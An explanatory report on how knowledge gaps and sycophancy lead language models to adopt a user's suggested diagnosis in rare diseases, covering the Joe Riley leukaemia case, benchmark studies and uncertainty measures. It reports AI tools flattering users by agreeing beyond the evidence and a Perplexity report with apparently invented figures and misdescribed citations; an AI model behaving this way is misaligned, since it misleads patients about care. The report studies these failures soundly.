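# How often and how strongly a language model's knowledge gaps lead it to adopt a user's diagnosis in rare cases

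## Rare diseases and language models asked for a diagnosis

Patients and doctors now ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, about medical cases, and many mention a diagnosis they already have in mind. Sometimes the model then adopts that diagnosis as its leading one, which can happen for two reasons. The model may have a knowledge gap, meaning that it learned too little about the relevant diseases to diagnose them or rule them out. Or training may have given it a habit of agreeing with users. Researchers call agreement that goes beyond what the user's information justifies sycophancy. The two causes are especially hard to tell apart in rare diseases, because models have had the least material about them to learn from.

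Teddy Rosenbluth reported Joe Riley's case for The New York Times, in an article that also ran in The Star as *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026). Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells that often moves slowly. In August 2024 his oncologist, Eddie Marzbani, told him it was time to start treatment, but Riley wanted to think about it. By their next meeting he had become convinced that he had Richter's transformation, a rare complication in which the leukaemia abruptly becomes aggressive, and that the recommended drugs would make it worse. Marzbani found no evidence of this in the laboratory results or the CT scans. Dana-Farber's *Scientists Map Genetic Evolution of Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia to Richter's Syndrome* (2022) puts the rate of the complication at up to 1% of patients with this leukaemia each year.

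Riley had been asking several AI tools about his cancer. His favourite was Perplexity, a search engine that uses AI to write answers with citations, and he sent Marzbani one of its reports as his evidence for refusing treatment. He often read the papers that the tools cited and tried, without medical training, to check that they matched the answers. His son Ben, who writes a newsletter about AI, emailed two experts whose research the report cited. One of them, David Bond, found studies "only peripherally related to the topic", percentages that looked made up, and a summary of his own research that he could not recognise. Both experts urged Riley to listen to his oncologist. Riley began treatment only when his health was failing, asked for a break after a few infusions, and died in December 2025.

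Accounts of the case differ on whether Perplexity or the patient first suggested Richter's. In his essay *The role of AI in the death of my father* (2026), Ben Riley writes that his father believed he had Richter's because Perplexity told him so. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical sycophancy, opens with the same case and describes the AI as having reinforced a belief that Riley's father held. Rosenbluth's article leaves open who named Richter's first. The error was the model's own if Perplexity did; otherwise the model adopted the father's diagnosis, for reasons that are still unknown.

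One case cannot show whether the model produced that report because it knew too little about how Richter's presents, or because it knew enough but was strongly inclined to agree. Search is another possible cause, since a query that contains the word "Richter's" will tend to return papers about Richter's, whatever the patient has. Separating these explanations would require giving the same system the same medical facts many times, with and without the suggested diagnosis, and then repeating the test for a disease that the model knows well. Ben Riley writes, "I don't think AI killed my father," and he thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that his father would have found some other research to justify avoiding treatment.

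### What makes a disease rare

Legal definitions of a rare disease are based on the number of people affected. In the United States, the Orphan Drug Act sets the limit at fewer than 200,000 people nationwide, according to the FDA, the country's drug regulator. That is about one person in 1,700 in a population of roughly 340 million. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 141/2000* (2000), which determines which medicines qualify for special incentives, uses a limit of five in 10,000, or one in 2,000. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that the reform replacing this regulation enters into force on 23 December 2026 and that most of its provisions apply from December 2028. The text that negotiators agreed before adoption keeps the five-in-10,000 limit, according to JD Supra's *Getting ready for the EU pharma package*.

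The World Health Assembly's *Enfermedades raras* (2025) puts the number of rare diseases at more than 7,000, while the FDA puts it at 10,000 or more. The FDA estimates that about one American in ten has a rare disease. But a family doctor with 2,000 patients would expect to have at most one patient with any particular rare disease, and none with most of them.

Rare diseases often go unrecognised because they tend to rank low in a doctor's differential diagnosis or to be missing from it. A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually with the most likely first, which the doctor narrows down with questions and tests. *Decoding Rarity* (Carbonari, Veltri and Guzzi, 2024) gives the example of hereditary transthyretin amyloidosis, which doctors often mistake for ordinary heart failure or nerve damage while the patient's organs deteriorate.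 Finding the right diagnosis can take years and involve several wrong ones. A patient who turns to a chatbot after such a history may well have a diagnosis to propose, and it may be right.

A disease's rarity only roughly predicts how little has been written about it. Cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease are both legally classified as rare, but both have a large literature. A model's knowledge gaps therefore need to be measured for each disease, not inferred from its legal classification.

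### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This random drawing is called sampling, and it is why asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

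Suppose a model is about to name a disease, and its probabilities are 60% for one name and 40% for another. Over many repetitions, it will give the first name about six times in ten. A setting called temperature changes these odds by raising each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescaling the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the split stays at 60 to 40. At 0.5 it becomes about 69 to 31, at 0.1 about 98 to 2, and at zero the software always picks the likelier name. A model can therefore give the same diagnosis every time even when its original probabilities are nearly even.

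A single answer doesn't show the reader how likely each diagnosis was. Once the software has drawn a name, every later token depends on that name, so the explanation will usually fit it. The 40% diagnosis can come with reasoning as fluent as the 60% one. Later tokens also depend on what the user wrote. If a doctor writes "I think this is sarcoidosis", that sentence shifts the probabilities of whatever comes next, and it would do so even in a model with no training in politeness.

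Most chatbots have had such training, though. A developer first trains a model to predict text, which gives it most of its medical knowledge. Later, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, called a preference model, on those choices. The preference model scores each answer. Usually, the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance for the higher-scoring answer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

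Training on human ratings makes a model clearer and more polite, but it also teaches the model whatever else raters liked, and people tend to like being agreed with. Manoranjan and colleagues cite earlier findings that preference models reward agreement with the user, and that the tendency to agree grows with instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. A model trained this way may agree with users even on subjects it knows well. If habit alone drives adoption, a model should adopt the user's diagnosis about as readily for familiar diseases as for obscure ones, whereas a knowledge gap should concentrate adoptions in cases where the model was unsure beforehand. The two can also work together, with a mild habit of agreement changing the model's answer only where it had no firm answer.

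### How researchers test models on diagnosis

Experiments on this subject mostly use one of two formats. In the first, multiple choice, the model reads a case and picks from a fixed list containing the right answer and several wrong ones, called distractors. The experimenter can then suggest a distractor and see whether the model switches to it. Answers are easy to score, and with many models the experimenter can read the probability of each option directly. The format has a weakness, especially for rare diseases, because the list shows the model the right answer. A model that would never have thought of the disease unaided may still recognise it when it is one of four options.

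In the other format, the model gives a differential diagnosis in free text. Manoranjan and colleagues had each model list its top five diagnoses in order and rate its confidence in each from 1 to 5. A simulated patient then pressed a belief over three further turns without adding any symptoms, and the model gave a fresh list each time. This is much closer to a consultation, and the model can abandon its first answer for a third diagnosis that nobody proposed. Scoring is harder because different names can mean the same disease. The team used software that converts medical terms into vectors, and counted two terms as the same diagnosis when their vectors were close enough. They ran every conversation five times to allow for random variation in the model's answers. They also included a simulated patient who only asked a clarifying question, since a model's list can change between turns even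 without disagreement.

Three question sets recur in this research:

- MedQA consists of short cases in the style of the United States medical licensing examination, each with one correct answer and three distractors.
- MedXpertQA is a harder set of specialist-level examination questions, with up to ten options each.
- DiagnosisArena draws on published case reports, which are longer and less formulaic than examination questions.

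DiagnosisArena is much harder than MedQA. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, answers 93.3% of MedQA questions correctly but names the right diagnosis in only 51.1% of DiagnosisArena cases, according to figures collected by Manoranjan and colleagues. DiagnosisArena's distractors are also closer to the correct diagnosis. In 26.4% of its cases, at least one distractor falls within the distance that the team's software treats as the same diagnosis, compared with 12.5% in MedQA. A scorer that used only that distance would count a model that switched to such a distractor as having kept the correct answer.

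None of the three is a collection of rare diseases, and researchers can remove the rare ones when they adapt the cases. Manoranjan and colleagues rewrote each case as the patient's own account, so they had to drop patients who could not plausibly give one, including every child under 12. This is sensible for a study of patients' beliefs, but 70% of rare diseases begin in childhood, according to the World Health Assembly's resolution. Results from the remaining 1,391 cases therefore apply to rare diseases in general only with some caution.

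### Two quantities

Measuring whether knowledge gaps make models adopt the user's diagnosis takes two numbers, one for how often it happens and one for how strong the effect is. An invented exchange shows the difference.

A doctor describes a 45-year-old man who has had burning pain in his hands and feet since boyhood, hardly sweats, and now has protein in his urine and a thickened heart muscle. The model gives Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder in which fatty material builds up in the cells, as the most likely diagnosis. The doctor replies that it looks more like amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein collects in the organs, but offers no new findings. The model then changes its answer to amyloidosis.

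That is an adoption, but a single exchange is weak evidence of its cause. Suppose the doctor had presented the case a hundred times without suggesting a diagnosis, and the model had put Fabry disease first 50 times, amyloidosis 10 times and other conditions 40 times. Suppose also that in a hundred conversations with the suggestion, it put amyloidosis first 60 times and Fabry disease 25 times. The strength of the effect is how far the suggestion moved those probabilities. Amyloidosis rose from 10% to 60%, and its odds relative to Fabry disease rose twelvefold, from 1:5 to 12:5.

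The frequency is the number of cases in every hundred where the model with the gap adopts the doctor's suggestion but the same model without the gap would not. Suppose the model in this case had thorough knowledge of Fabry disease. Without a suggestion, it would diagnose Fabry disease 96 times in a hundred and amyloidosis twice. If the doctor suggested amyloidosis, it would diagnose Fabry disease 80 times and amyloidosis 20 times. Fabry disease would still be well ahead, so the gap caused the model to adopt the doctor's diagnosis. If the model had switched to amyloidosis even without the gap, the gap would not have been the cause.

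The doctor's remark pushed both versions of the model equally hard. In the twin, too, it raised the odds of amyloidosis against Fabry disease twelvefold, from 1:48 to 1:4. The knowledge gap left the model with so slight a preference that an ordinary amount of agreeableness was enough to overturn it, but it did not make the model more agreeable. When two diagnoses stand at 48% and 46%, even a barely measurable push leads the model to adopt the user's diagnosis, and counting adoptions alone would make that push look strong. Whether a twelvefold push is too strong depends on how often a doctor who says "amyloidosis" is right.

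## What a model does not know about rare diseases

In the Fabry example, the model adopted the user's diagnosis because it had learned too little about Fabry disease. It is hard to find out whether real models have such gaps, and for which diseases, partly because people use "rare case" to mean four different things.

### Four kinds of rare case

The legal definitions count patients. A disease can be rare by that count and still have a large literature, as cystic fibrosis does.

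A disease can also be rare in a model's training text. VEXAS syndrome, an inflammatory disease that mostly affects older men, had no name until researchers described it in 2020. A model trained only on earlier text would have no description of it, no matter how many people had the disease.

A model with good knowledge of a common disease may still miss it in a patient with unusual symptoms. Coeliac disease, for example, affects about one person in a hundred, and medical textbooks cover it. Occasionally, though, its first sign is an unsteady walk, with no digestive trouble.

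Some questions are hard even when the model has no gap in its knowledge. Fever, a cough and crackles in the lungs can come from a virus or a bacterium. Both are common, and the model would need a test result, not more medical knowledge, to tell which one a patient has. A rare disease can also be easy to recognise. Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body, affects roughly one person in 30,000, but an exam question that mentions copper-coloured rings around the irises clearly points to it.

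A shortage of text about a disease leads to a gap in the model's knowledge. An unusual presentation may also involve a gap, for example if the model never learned that coeliac disease can affect balance. The cough can be hard to diagnose without one, so a low score on a hard set of questions is not in itself evidence of a gap.

### Out of distribution

Machine-learning researchers treat training data as random draws from a probability distribution over possible texts. They call an input "out of distribution" if that distribution would hardly ever produce anything like it. Models tend to do worse on such inputs because training included few similar examples that could correct their errors.

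For the leading models, nobody outside the developer can directly check whether the training text included cases similar to a given one, because developers keep that text private. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but the download doesn't include the training text. Even someone who had the text would need to decide what counts as a similar case. Searching for the disease's name would miss passages that use only its older names, and would return lists that mention the disease without describing it.

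A case can also look exotic even though the model was trained on a report about the same patient. Many diagnostic test sets come from published case reports, and Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Score, Two Decisions* that the same reports are in the models' training data.

Researchers therefore use stand-ins for familiarity. The older one is text frequency, which comes from work on "long-tail" knowledge, where a few topics get most of the mentions and a great many others get only a handful each. Kandpal and colleagues' *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023) is part of this work. Jiang and colleagues describe this literature as defining rarity by how often something appears in the training text. The study by Jiang and colleagues groups diseases by how many people have them.

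### Accuracy by prevalence

Jiang and colleagues drew 2,000 cases at random from Phenopacket Store, a public collection of 10,374 patient cases. Each case lists standardised findings, such as "seizures" or "short stature", and the patient's confirmed genetic diagnosis. The researchers sorted the cases by disease prevalence using Orphanet, a European database of rare diseases. They classed 939 cases as "ultra-rare", meaning that the disease affects fewer than one person in 100,000. Diseases with a prevalence of one in 100,000 or more were "less-rare", and those whose prevalence Orphanet doesn't document went into a third group.

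Each model read only the list of findings, then ranked its five most likely diagnoses and gave a confidence for each. Software matched the names to a catalogue of inherited diseases. The table shows the share of cases in which the model ranked the confirmed diagnosis first.

| System | Less-rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Seven small open-weight models | 32.9–40.6% | 1.4–4.6% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, an eighth small model | 7.2% | 0.7% |
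| Baichuan-M2-32B, the best of five medical models | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Phenotype-matching retriever (no language model) | 31.4% | 25.6% |

Nearly all the small models, which a hospital could run on its own computers, diagnosed about 40% of the less-rare cases correctly and almost none of the ultra-rare ones. Accuracy also fell with rarity within the ultra-rare group. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right in 45.8% of cases where the disease affects 1 to 9 people in 100,000, 18.2% where it affects 1 to 9 in a million, and 0.4% where it affects fewer than one in a million.

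DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model, did much better on ultra-rare diseases but still lost more than half its accuracy there. The gain from reasoning is smaller than it looks in the table. With reasoning on, the model returned a usable answer for only 849 of the 939 ultra-rare cases, and the missing ones were harder than average. On the cases it answered both with and without reasoning, reasoning added 1.9 percentage points. Stronger commercial models may do better still.

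A few well-known diseases account for much of the drop. In the full collection, the less-rare group has 1,167 cases but only 81 diseases, and 405 of those cases are neurofibromatosis type 1, a disorder that causes tumours along the nerves. It affects about one person in 3,000, which makes it rare by the European definition, but genetics textbooks routinely cover it. When Jiang and colleagues gave each disease equal weight instead of each patient, the small models' accuracy on less-rare diseases fell to around 10%. With this weighting, their accuracy was about two to six times higher on less-rare diseases than on ultra-rare ones, compared with roughly nine to 25 times higher when each patient counted equally.

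The bare list of findings probably lowered all the scores. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, trained a model called RaDaR and tested it on records from Peking Union Medical College Hospital. RaDaR had the right disease among its top five in 66.92% of cases when given the full record, but in only 35.07% when given just a list of findings. Using only the list also lowered its accuracy considerably at two other hospitals. The scores in the table are therefore a better guide to the difference between the groups than to how a model would do with a doctor's full notes.

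### Whether the cases are hard in themselves

The retriever in the table's last row tests whether a list of findings is enough to identify an ultra-rare disease. It holds a profile of typical findings for each of 8,553 diseases, compares the patient's findings with every profile, and ranks the diseases by overlap. Each finding is weighted by the negative natural logarithm of the fraction of diseases that have it, so findings that few diseases share count for more. A finding present in one disease in ten gets a weight of 2.3, and one present in one in a thousand gets 6.9.

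This simple program ranked the correct disease first in 25.6% of ultra-rare cases, not far below its 31.4% on less-rare ones. In at least the ultra-rare cases it got right, the findings were enough to identify the disease.

That 25.6% is uncertain. For about 61% of the ultra-rare cases, the paper that described the patient was also a source for the disease's profile, so the retriever was partly matching patients against descriptions of themselves. Without correction, it scored 49.4%. Jiang and colleagues got 25.6% by deleting from the correct disease's profile every finding that only the patient's own paper supported. Under a stricter rule, which deleted every finding that paper supported even when other papers confirmed it, the score fell to 5.2%. They treat 5.2% and 25.6% as the ends of a range. The stricter rule surely deletes too much, since a paper about a patient with the disease will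 naturally report its real symptoms. On 243 ultra-rare cases from three collections compiled by other groups, the same retriever scored 23.0%, with scores on the individual collections ranging from zero to 53.8%.

The upper end of the range therefore looks more plausible, and there the small models clearly miss diagnoses that the findings support. At 5.2%, the retriever would beat only the five weakest of the eight models. The comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Pro is inconclusive at either end of the range, because the gap between 25.6% and 22.4% could be chance and DeepSeek-V4-Pro led by 19.3% to 9.7% in the ultra-rare cases where the patient's own paper supported none of the matching findings. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese et al., 2026) also found that language models performed worse than traditional rare-disease software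 on 5,213 published cases.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models fail to use the evidence they are given, and that lack of exposure to the diseases is not the problem. The retriever alone doesn't establish this, because it comes with thousands of disease profiles, whereas a language model has to have learned them. A model that had never read about a disease would fail in the same way.

Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) come closer to separating the two in *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*. They gave six models the names of 10,892 diseases and asked for each disease's main features and the genes that cause it. The models' lists of features matched the expert lists poorly. The score was the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists, and it was typically below 0.10 for all six models. For example,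 if a model lists ten features and the experts list fifteen, with two in common, the score is 2/23, or about 0.09. The models did better on genes, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically recovering 64% of the known genes and GPT-4o 61%.

Then Groza and colleagues loaded the models' descriptions into LIRICAL, a program that ranks diseases by how well they fit a patient, and ran it on about 8,000 cases. LIRICAL did as well with Claude's descriptions as with Orphanet's expert-written ones, though it did better with a second expert source. But when the models themselves diagnosed the same patients, they seldom ranked the right disease in their top ten in more than 10% of cases. So part of the models' apparent ignorance of rare diseases is a failure to name a disease from its description, even though they could often give a useful description from the name.

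### Patients or text

Groza and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a disease's prevalence and how well the models described it. Leydig cell hypoplasia, an ultra-rare disorder of sexual development, scored about as well as the much more common tuberous sclerosis. The researchers argue that this refutes the idea that models' knowledge of a disease merely reflects how often it appears on the web. But a disease's prevalence doesn't always match how often it appears on the web, as neurofibromatosis shows. Their similarity measure also gives credit for general terms like "intellectual disability", which fit many genetic diseases, and this could hide a real difference between well-known and obscure ones.

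The largest test set for rare diseases, *RareArena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, The Lancet Digital Health), suggests that a model's accuracy depends more on how much has been written about a disease than on how common it is. It contains tens of thousands of cases from published reports. According to Jiang and colleagues, *RareArena* found no decline in accuracy as prevalence fell, and attributed the differences it did find to how often each disease appears in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. Jiang and colleagues reply that *RareArena* draws its cases from the same literature that models learn from, so it includes only diseases that have been written up.

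A language model learns about diseases from text, so the number of people with a disease can affect the model's accuracy only through what people write, or because very rare diseases differ from others in some way that makes them harder to diagnose. Jiang and colleagues tried to hold the amount of writing fixed. They couldn't count mentions in the training data, so they used the number of cases of each disease in Phenopacket Store instead. When they compared less-rare and ultra-rare diseases with the same number of cases, the accuracy gap was 95% of its original size. When they paired each less-rare disease with the ultra-rare one closest to it in case count, the gap was 107% of its original size.

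Case counts probably don't measure training text well, which makes those results less striking. A count from one database leaves out the reviews, patient leaflets and encyclopaedia entries written about well-known diseases. The pairing also produced only 13 pairs. Jiang and colleagues say that the controls limit the explanation based on training text but don't rule it out.

Confusion between similar diseases seems to explain few of the errors on ultra-rare genetic diseases, even though many of these diseases are numbered subtypes of one condition. Jiang and colleagues graded 923 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave on ultra-rare cases, and 86.7% named a disease unrelated to the right one by gene, disorder or diagnostic category.

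Two further results are consistent with the idea that models know little about rare diseases because little has been written about them. The models did almost as badly on diseases of undocumented prevalence, which have probably been studied little, as on ultra-rare ones. The second result concerns RaDaR, whose developers generated 104,666 artificial cases for its training because real ones were scarce. Chen and colleagues report that, on cases without confirmatory test results, RaDaR beat the next-best model by 1.07 percentage points for diseases affecting 1 to 5 people in 10,000 and by 6.90 points for the rarest. This is only suggestive, because RaDaR also differs from its rivals in other ways. On balance, the amount written about a disease seems to predict a model's gaps better than the number of patients does.

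### What other tests add

In RareArena's screening task, the model gets each case without the results of any confirmatory tests, and GPT-4o put the right disease first 33.1% of the time. In the confirmation task, the model gets the complete information, and GPT-4o put the right disease first 64.2% of the time. The two tasks don't contain exactly the same cases, but GPT-4o had the same knowledge of diseases in both, so many of its screening errors must have come from missing case information rather than gaps in its knowledge.

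In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 1,000 hospital patients for rare diseases, had four medical students check the results, and ended up with 145 patients. Their software extracted about 128 findings per patient, many of which presumably had nothing to do with the rare disease. The best of five open models, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked a patient's rare disease first 20.31% of the time and in its top ten 40.10% of the time. The models did best on patients whose findings closely matched the documented picture of the disease, so some of the failures probably came from unusual or cluttered presentations of diseases the models knew. The study didn't group diseases by prevalence or include common ones for comparison, so it can't show how much rarity itself mattered.

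Looking up information seems to help language models diagnose rare diseases. *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (*Nature*, 2026) describes DeepRare, which gives language models more than 40 specialised tools and current medical sources. *AI Tool Sets New Standard in Diagnosing Rare Diseases* reports that DeepRare ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57.18% of cases on average, compared with about 33% for the next-best system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

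RareArena and MIMIC-RD contain only patients who have a rare disease, so they can't show how often a model diagnoses a rare disease in someone who doesn't have one. To measure this, *RareLens* (2026) includes 114,689 cases of other diseases in its test set alongside 42,836 rare ones. Such cases matter here because people with common conditions also come to chatbots convinced that they have something rare.

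### Gaps without doubt

The models in the prevalence study were confident even where they lacked knowledge, although a knowledge gap might be expected to make a model hesitant and therefore easy to sway. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Jiang and colleagues measured an average difference of 42 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy on less-rare diseases. On ultra-rare diseases the difference was 73 points, because the model's accuracy fell sharply and its stated confidence did not fall as much.

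An inflated confidence score can still be useful if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer on ultra-rare cases, the right answer has the higher confidence about 90% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but only 51% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, which is close to chance. The probabilities that Qwen2.5-VL-32B assigned to its own words were misleading on ultra-rare cases, because they tended to be higher for wrong answers.

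Even a perfect confidence score couldn't make these models reliable. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gets 4.3% of ultra-rare cases right. If a doctor accepted only the 10% of its answers with the highest confidence, at least 57% of those would still be wrong.

A knowledge gap can leave a model confidently wrong. Such a model might resist a user's correct diagnosis, and researchers who relied on its stated confidence would class it as well informed. They can also look for doubt by asking the same question many times and measuring how much the answers vary, though a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

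### The patient's disease and the suggested one

When a user suggests a diagnosis, the model can lack knowledge of either the suggested disease or the one the patient has. It has no strong alternative to offer if it knows little about the patient's actual disease. If it knows little about the suggested disease, it can't rule that disease out, because doing so requires knowing something that counts against it, such as a symptom that the disease nearly always causes and this patient lacks.

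The table shows the four combinations. "Rare" here means a disease the model has learned poorly, and "common" means one it has learned well.

| Patient's disease | Suggestion | Example | The model's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | Gout in the big toe; the user suggests a skin infection | It knows both diseases and can compare them. |
| Rare | Common | Hereditary transthyretin amyloidosis; the user suggests ordinary heart failure | It may not think of amyloidosis, but could notice that heart failure doesn't explain numb feet. |
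| Common | Rare | Panic attacks; the user suggests phaeochromocytoma, a tumour that releases adrenaline | It has a good answer, but may not know what would rule out the tumour. |
| Rare | Rare | The recessive form of Robinow syndrome, a skeletal disorder; the user suggests the dominant form | It has no firm answer and little to hold against the suggestion. |

Adoption of the user's diagnosis in the gout case is the best evidence of a habit of agreeing, because the model has no relevant knowledge gap. The amyloidosis case shows a familiar way for a rare disease to go undiagnosed, and a model that agrees with the doctor there repeats the doctor's mistake.

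A normal blood test for the breakdown products of adrenaline makes phaeochromocytoma very unlikely. A model that hasn't learned this could read the normal result and still accept the user's diagnosis. Similarly, the laboratory results and scans in Joe Riley's case counted against Richter's only for someone who knew how Richter's affects them. But not knowing about the suggested disease could also make a model less likely to adopt it, because the model may give an unfamiliar disease such a low probability that the user's remark isn't enough to put it first. Experiments with invented diseases, which no model can know anything about, test which of these happens.

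Jiang and colleagues' retriever confused the dominant and recessive forms of Robinow syndrome. A genetic test panel would still find the cause, but the parents could get the wrong advice about the risk to future children. Each further child has a one-in-four chance of being affected in the recessive form, while the risk in the dominant form is usually much lower if neither parent has the condition.

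A doctor's suggestion can also supply a diagnosis that a model missed. The models that Groza and colleagues tested could describe many diseases that they failed to name from a patient's findings. If a doctor asks, "Could this be Fabry disease?", such a model can compare what it knows about the disease with the patient's findings. It may then adopt the suggestion because the disease fits, but to an observer this looks the same as deferring to the doctor.

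## Measuring a model's uncertainty before the user speaks

Researchers estimate a model's uncertainty about a case from its answers in separate conversations where no one suggests a diagnosis. Once a doctor has asked "Could this be Fabry disease?", the model's answers can't show how uncertain it was before the question. The estimate is useful for studying knowledge gaps only if it reflects gaps in the model's knowledge, and a model's answers can vary for other reasons.

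### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who doesn't know Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they are whether a coin will land heads or tails. They can look up the word and learn that it means head, but they can't find out how the coin will land by reading.

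A model may be uncertain about a diagnosis because it lacks knowledge or because the description fits more than one disease. Suppose a four-year-old boy keeps bleeding into his knees, his blood is slow to clot in a standard test, and his mother's brother has the same trouble. These findings fit haemophilia A and haemophilia B equally well, because the two diseases differ only in which clotting factor is missing. With only this description, even a perfect doctor would put haemophilia A at about 80%, since it is about four times as common. A model that answered "haemophilia A" 80 times in a hundred and "haemophilia B" the other 20 could therefore know everything about both diseases.

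Measuring the boy's clotting factors would resolve this uncertainty, so in a sense it is reducible too. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that "reducible" is a blurry notion, and show how adding one feature to the description can make two overlapping groups separable. To find out whether a model lacks medical knowledge or only a fact about the patient, a researcher can add the missing test result and ask again. If the answers converge on the right disease, the model lacked only that fact. If they still vary, the model probably lacks the knowledge to interpret the result.

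Existing measures of uncertainty don't make this distinction by themselves. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 of them on 539 questions, each written in three versions. One version has a single right answer, one has several (as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one is too vague to answer. All 16 measures became worse at picking out wrong answers when questions had several right answers or when the researchers mixed in vague ones. Uncertainty scores rose for questions with several right answers and fell for vague ones, so a patient's sketchy account of symptoms might make a model look surer than it should be.

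*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) likewise concludes that even a combination of measures doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, notes that many methods estimate only the total uncertainty.

### Answer entropy

Answer entropy expresses the variety in a model's answers as a single number. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, used it to study how uncertainty affects switching. They asked six open-weight models each question 100 times at a temperature of 1, and GPT-5.4 50 times to save money. The share of answers that went to each option served as its estimated probability, p. The entropy, H, is then:

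H = −Σ p log₂ p

The formula multiplies each answer's share by the base-2 logarithm of that share, adds the results and reverses the sign. The result is in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose a model reads about a woman with swollen lymph nodes in her chest. It answers sarcoidosis 60 times out of 100, tuberculosis 30 times and lymphoma 10 times. Sarcoidosis contributes 0.6 × 0.737 = 0.442 bits, tuberculosis 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.521, and lymphoma 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.332. The total is about 1.30 bits.

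Entropy is zero when every answer is the same and highest when the answers are evenly split. Four options chosen 25 times each give 2 bits, and ten options chosen equally often give 3.32. The perfect doctor's 80:20 split for the boy with haemophilia gives 0.72 bits. A model with zero entropy on that case would be more certain than the description justifies.

Even if a model gives the same answer a hundred times, an alternative could still have a probability of up to about 3%, by the usual 95% standard. An alternative with a 3% chance on each try would fail to appear in a hundred tries about 5% of the time. The limit is about 6% after 50 identical answers and 26% after ten. The doctor's remark in the Fabry example multiplied the odds of amyloidosis by twelve, and the same increase in odds would raise a 3% alternative to about 27%. Some switches by a model that seemed certain could therefore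 be to an alternative that already had a small probability but didn't appear in the samples.

In multiple-choice tests, a model may also favour an answer because of its position in the list. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that option order accounted for part of the agreement between a model's answers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, shuffled the options before each of ten answers, so a model that always picked the second option would no longer look certain.

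### Other measures

Several other measures are cheaper, or work on free text.

| Measure | How it works | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Reads the probability of the answer the model wrote | One answer and access to probabilities | Reasoning or a long explanation before the answer can distort it |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model to rate its certainty, often from 0 to 100 | Only the model's text | Ratings bunch near the top |
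| P(True) | Asks the model whether its answer is true, and reads the probability of "true" | Access to probabilities | The model may repeat its own mistake |
| Semantic entropy | Groups free-text answers by meaning, then computes entropy | About ten answers and software to compare them | Long answers, or answers that differ only in detail |
| Hidden-state probe | A small program learns to spot errors from the model's internal activity | Access to the model's internals and answers already marked right or wrong | Plausible errors and unfamiliar subjects |

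Researchers usually compare these measures by AUROC, the probability that a measure gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A random measure scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, tested nine models on 2,522 questions from MedQA. Typical stated confidence was 90 or more out of 100 for every model, and its AUROC ranged from about 0.5 to 0.7. The AUROC for the probability of the chosen letter was higher, from about 0.7 to 0.87. The team left out the Claude and Gemini models because their developers didn't provide token probabilities at the time.

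Token probabilities can mislead when a model explains or reasons before answering. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied a system in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, answers each question eight times and looks up evidence if the answers differ. On MedQA, the entropy of the answers had an AUROC of 0.68, P(True) 0.60 and stated confidence 0.59. The average token probability had an AUROC of 0.40, so it tended to be higher for wrong answers. Unlike the probability of the answer letter, this average covers every word of a long written analysis, so it partly measures how predictable the prose is.

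Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found a similar reversal within one model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, on mathematics and science questions. A high answer probability indicated a right answer when reasoning was switched off but a wrong answer when it was on.

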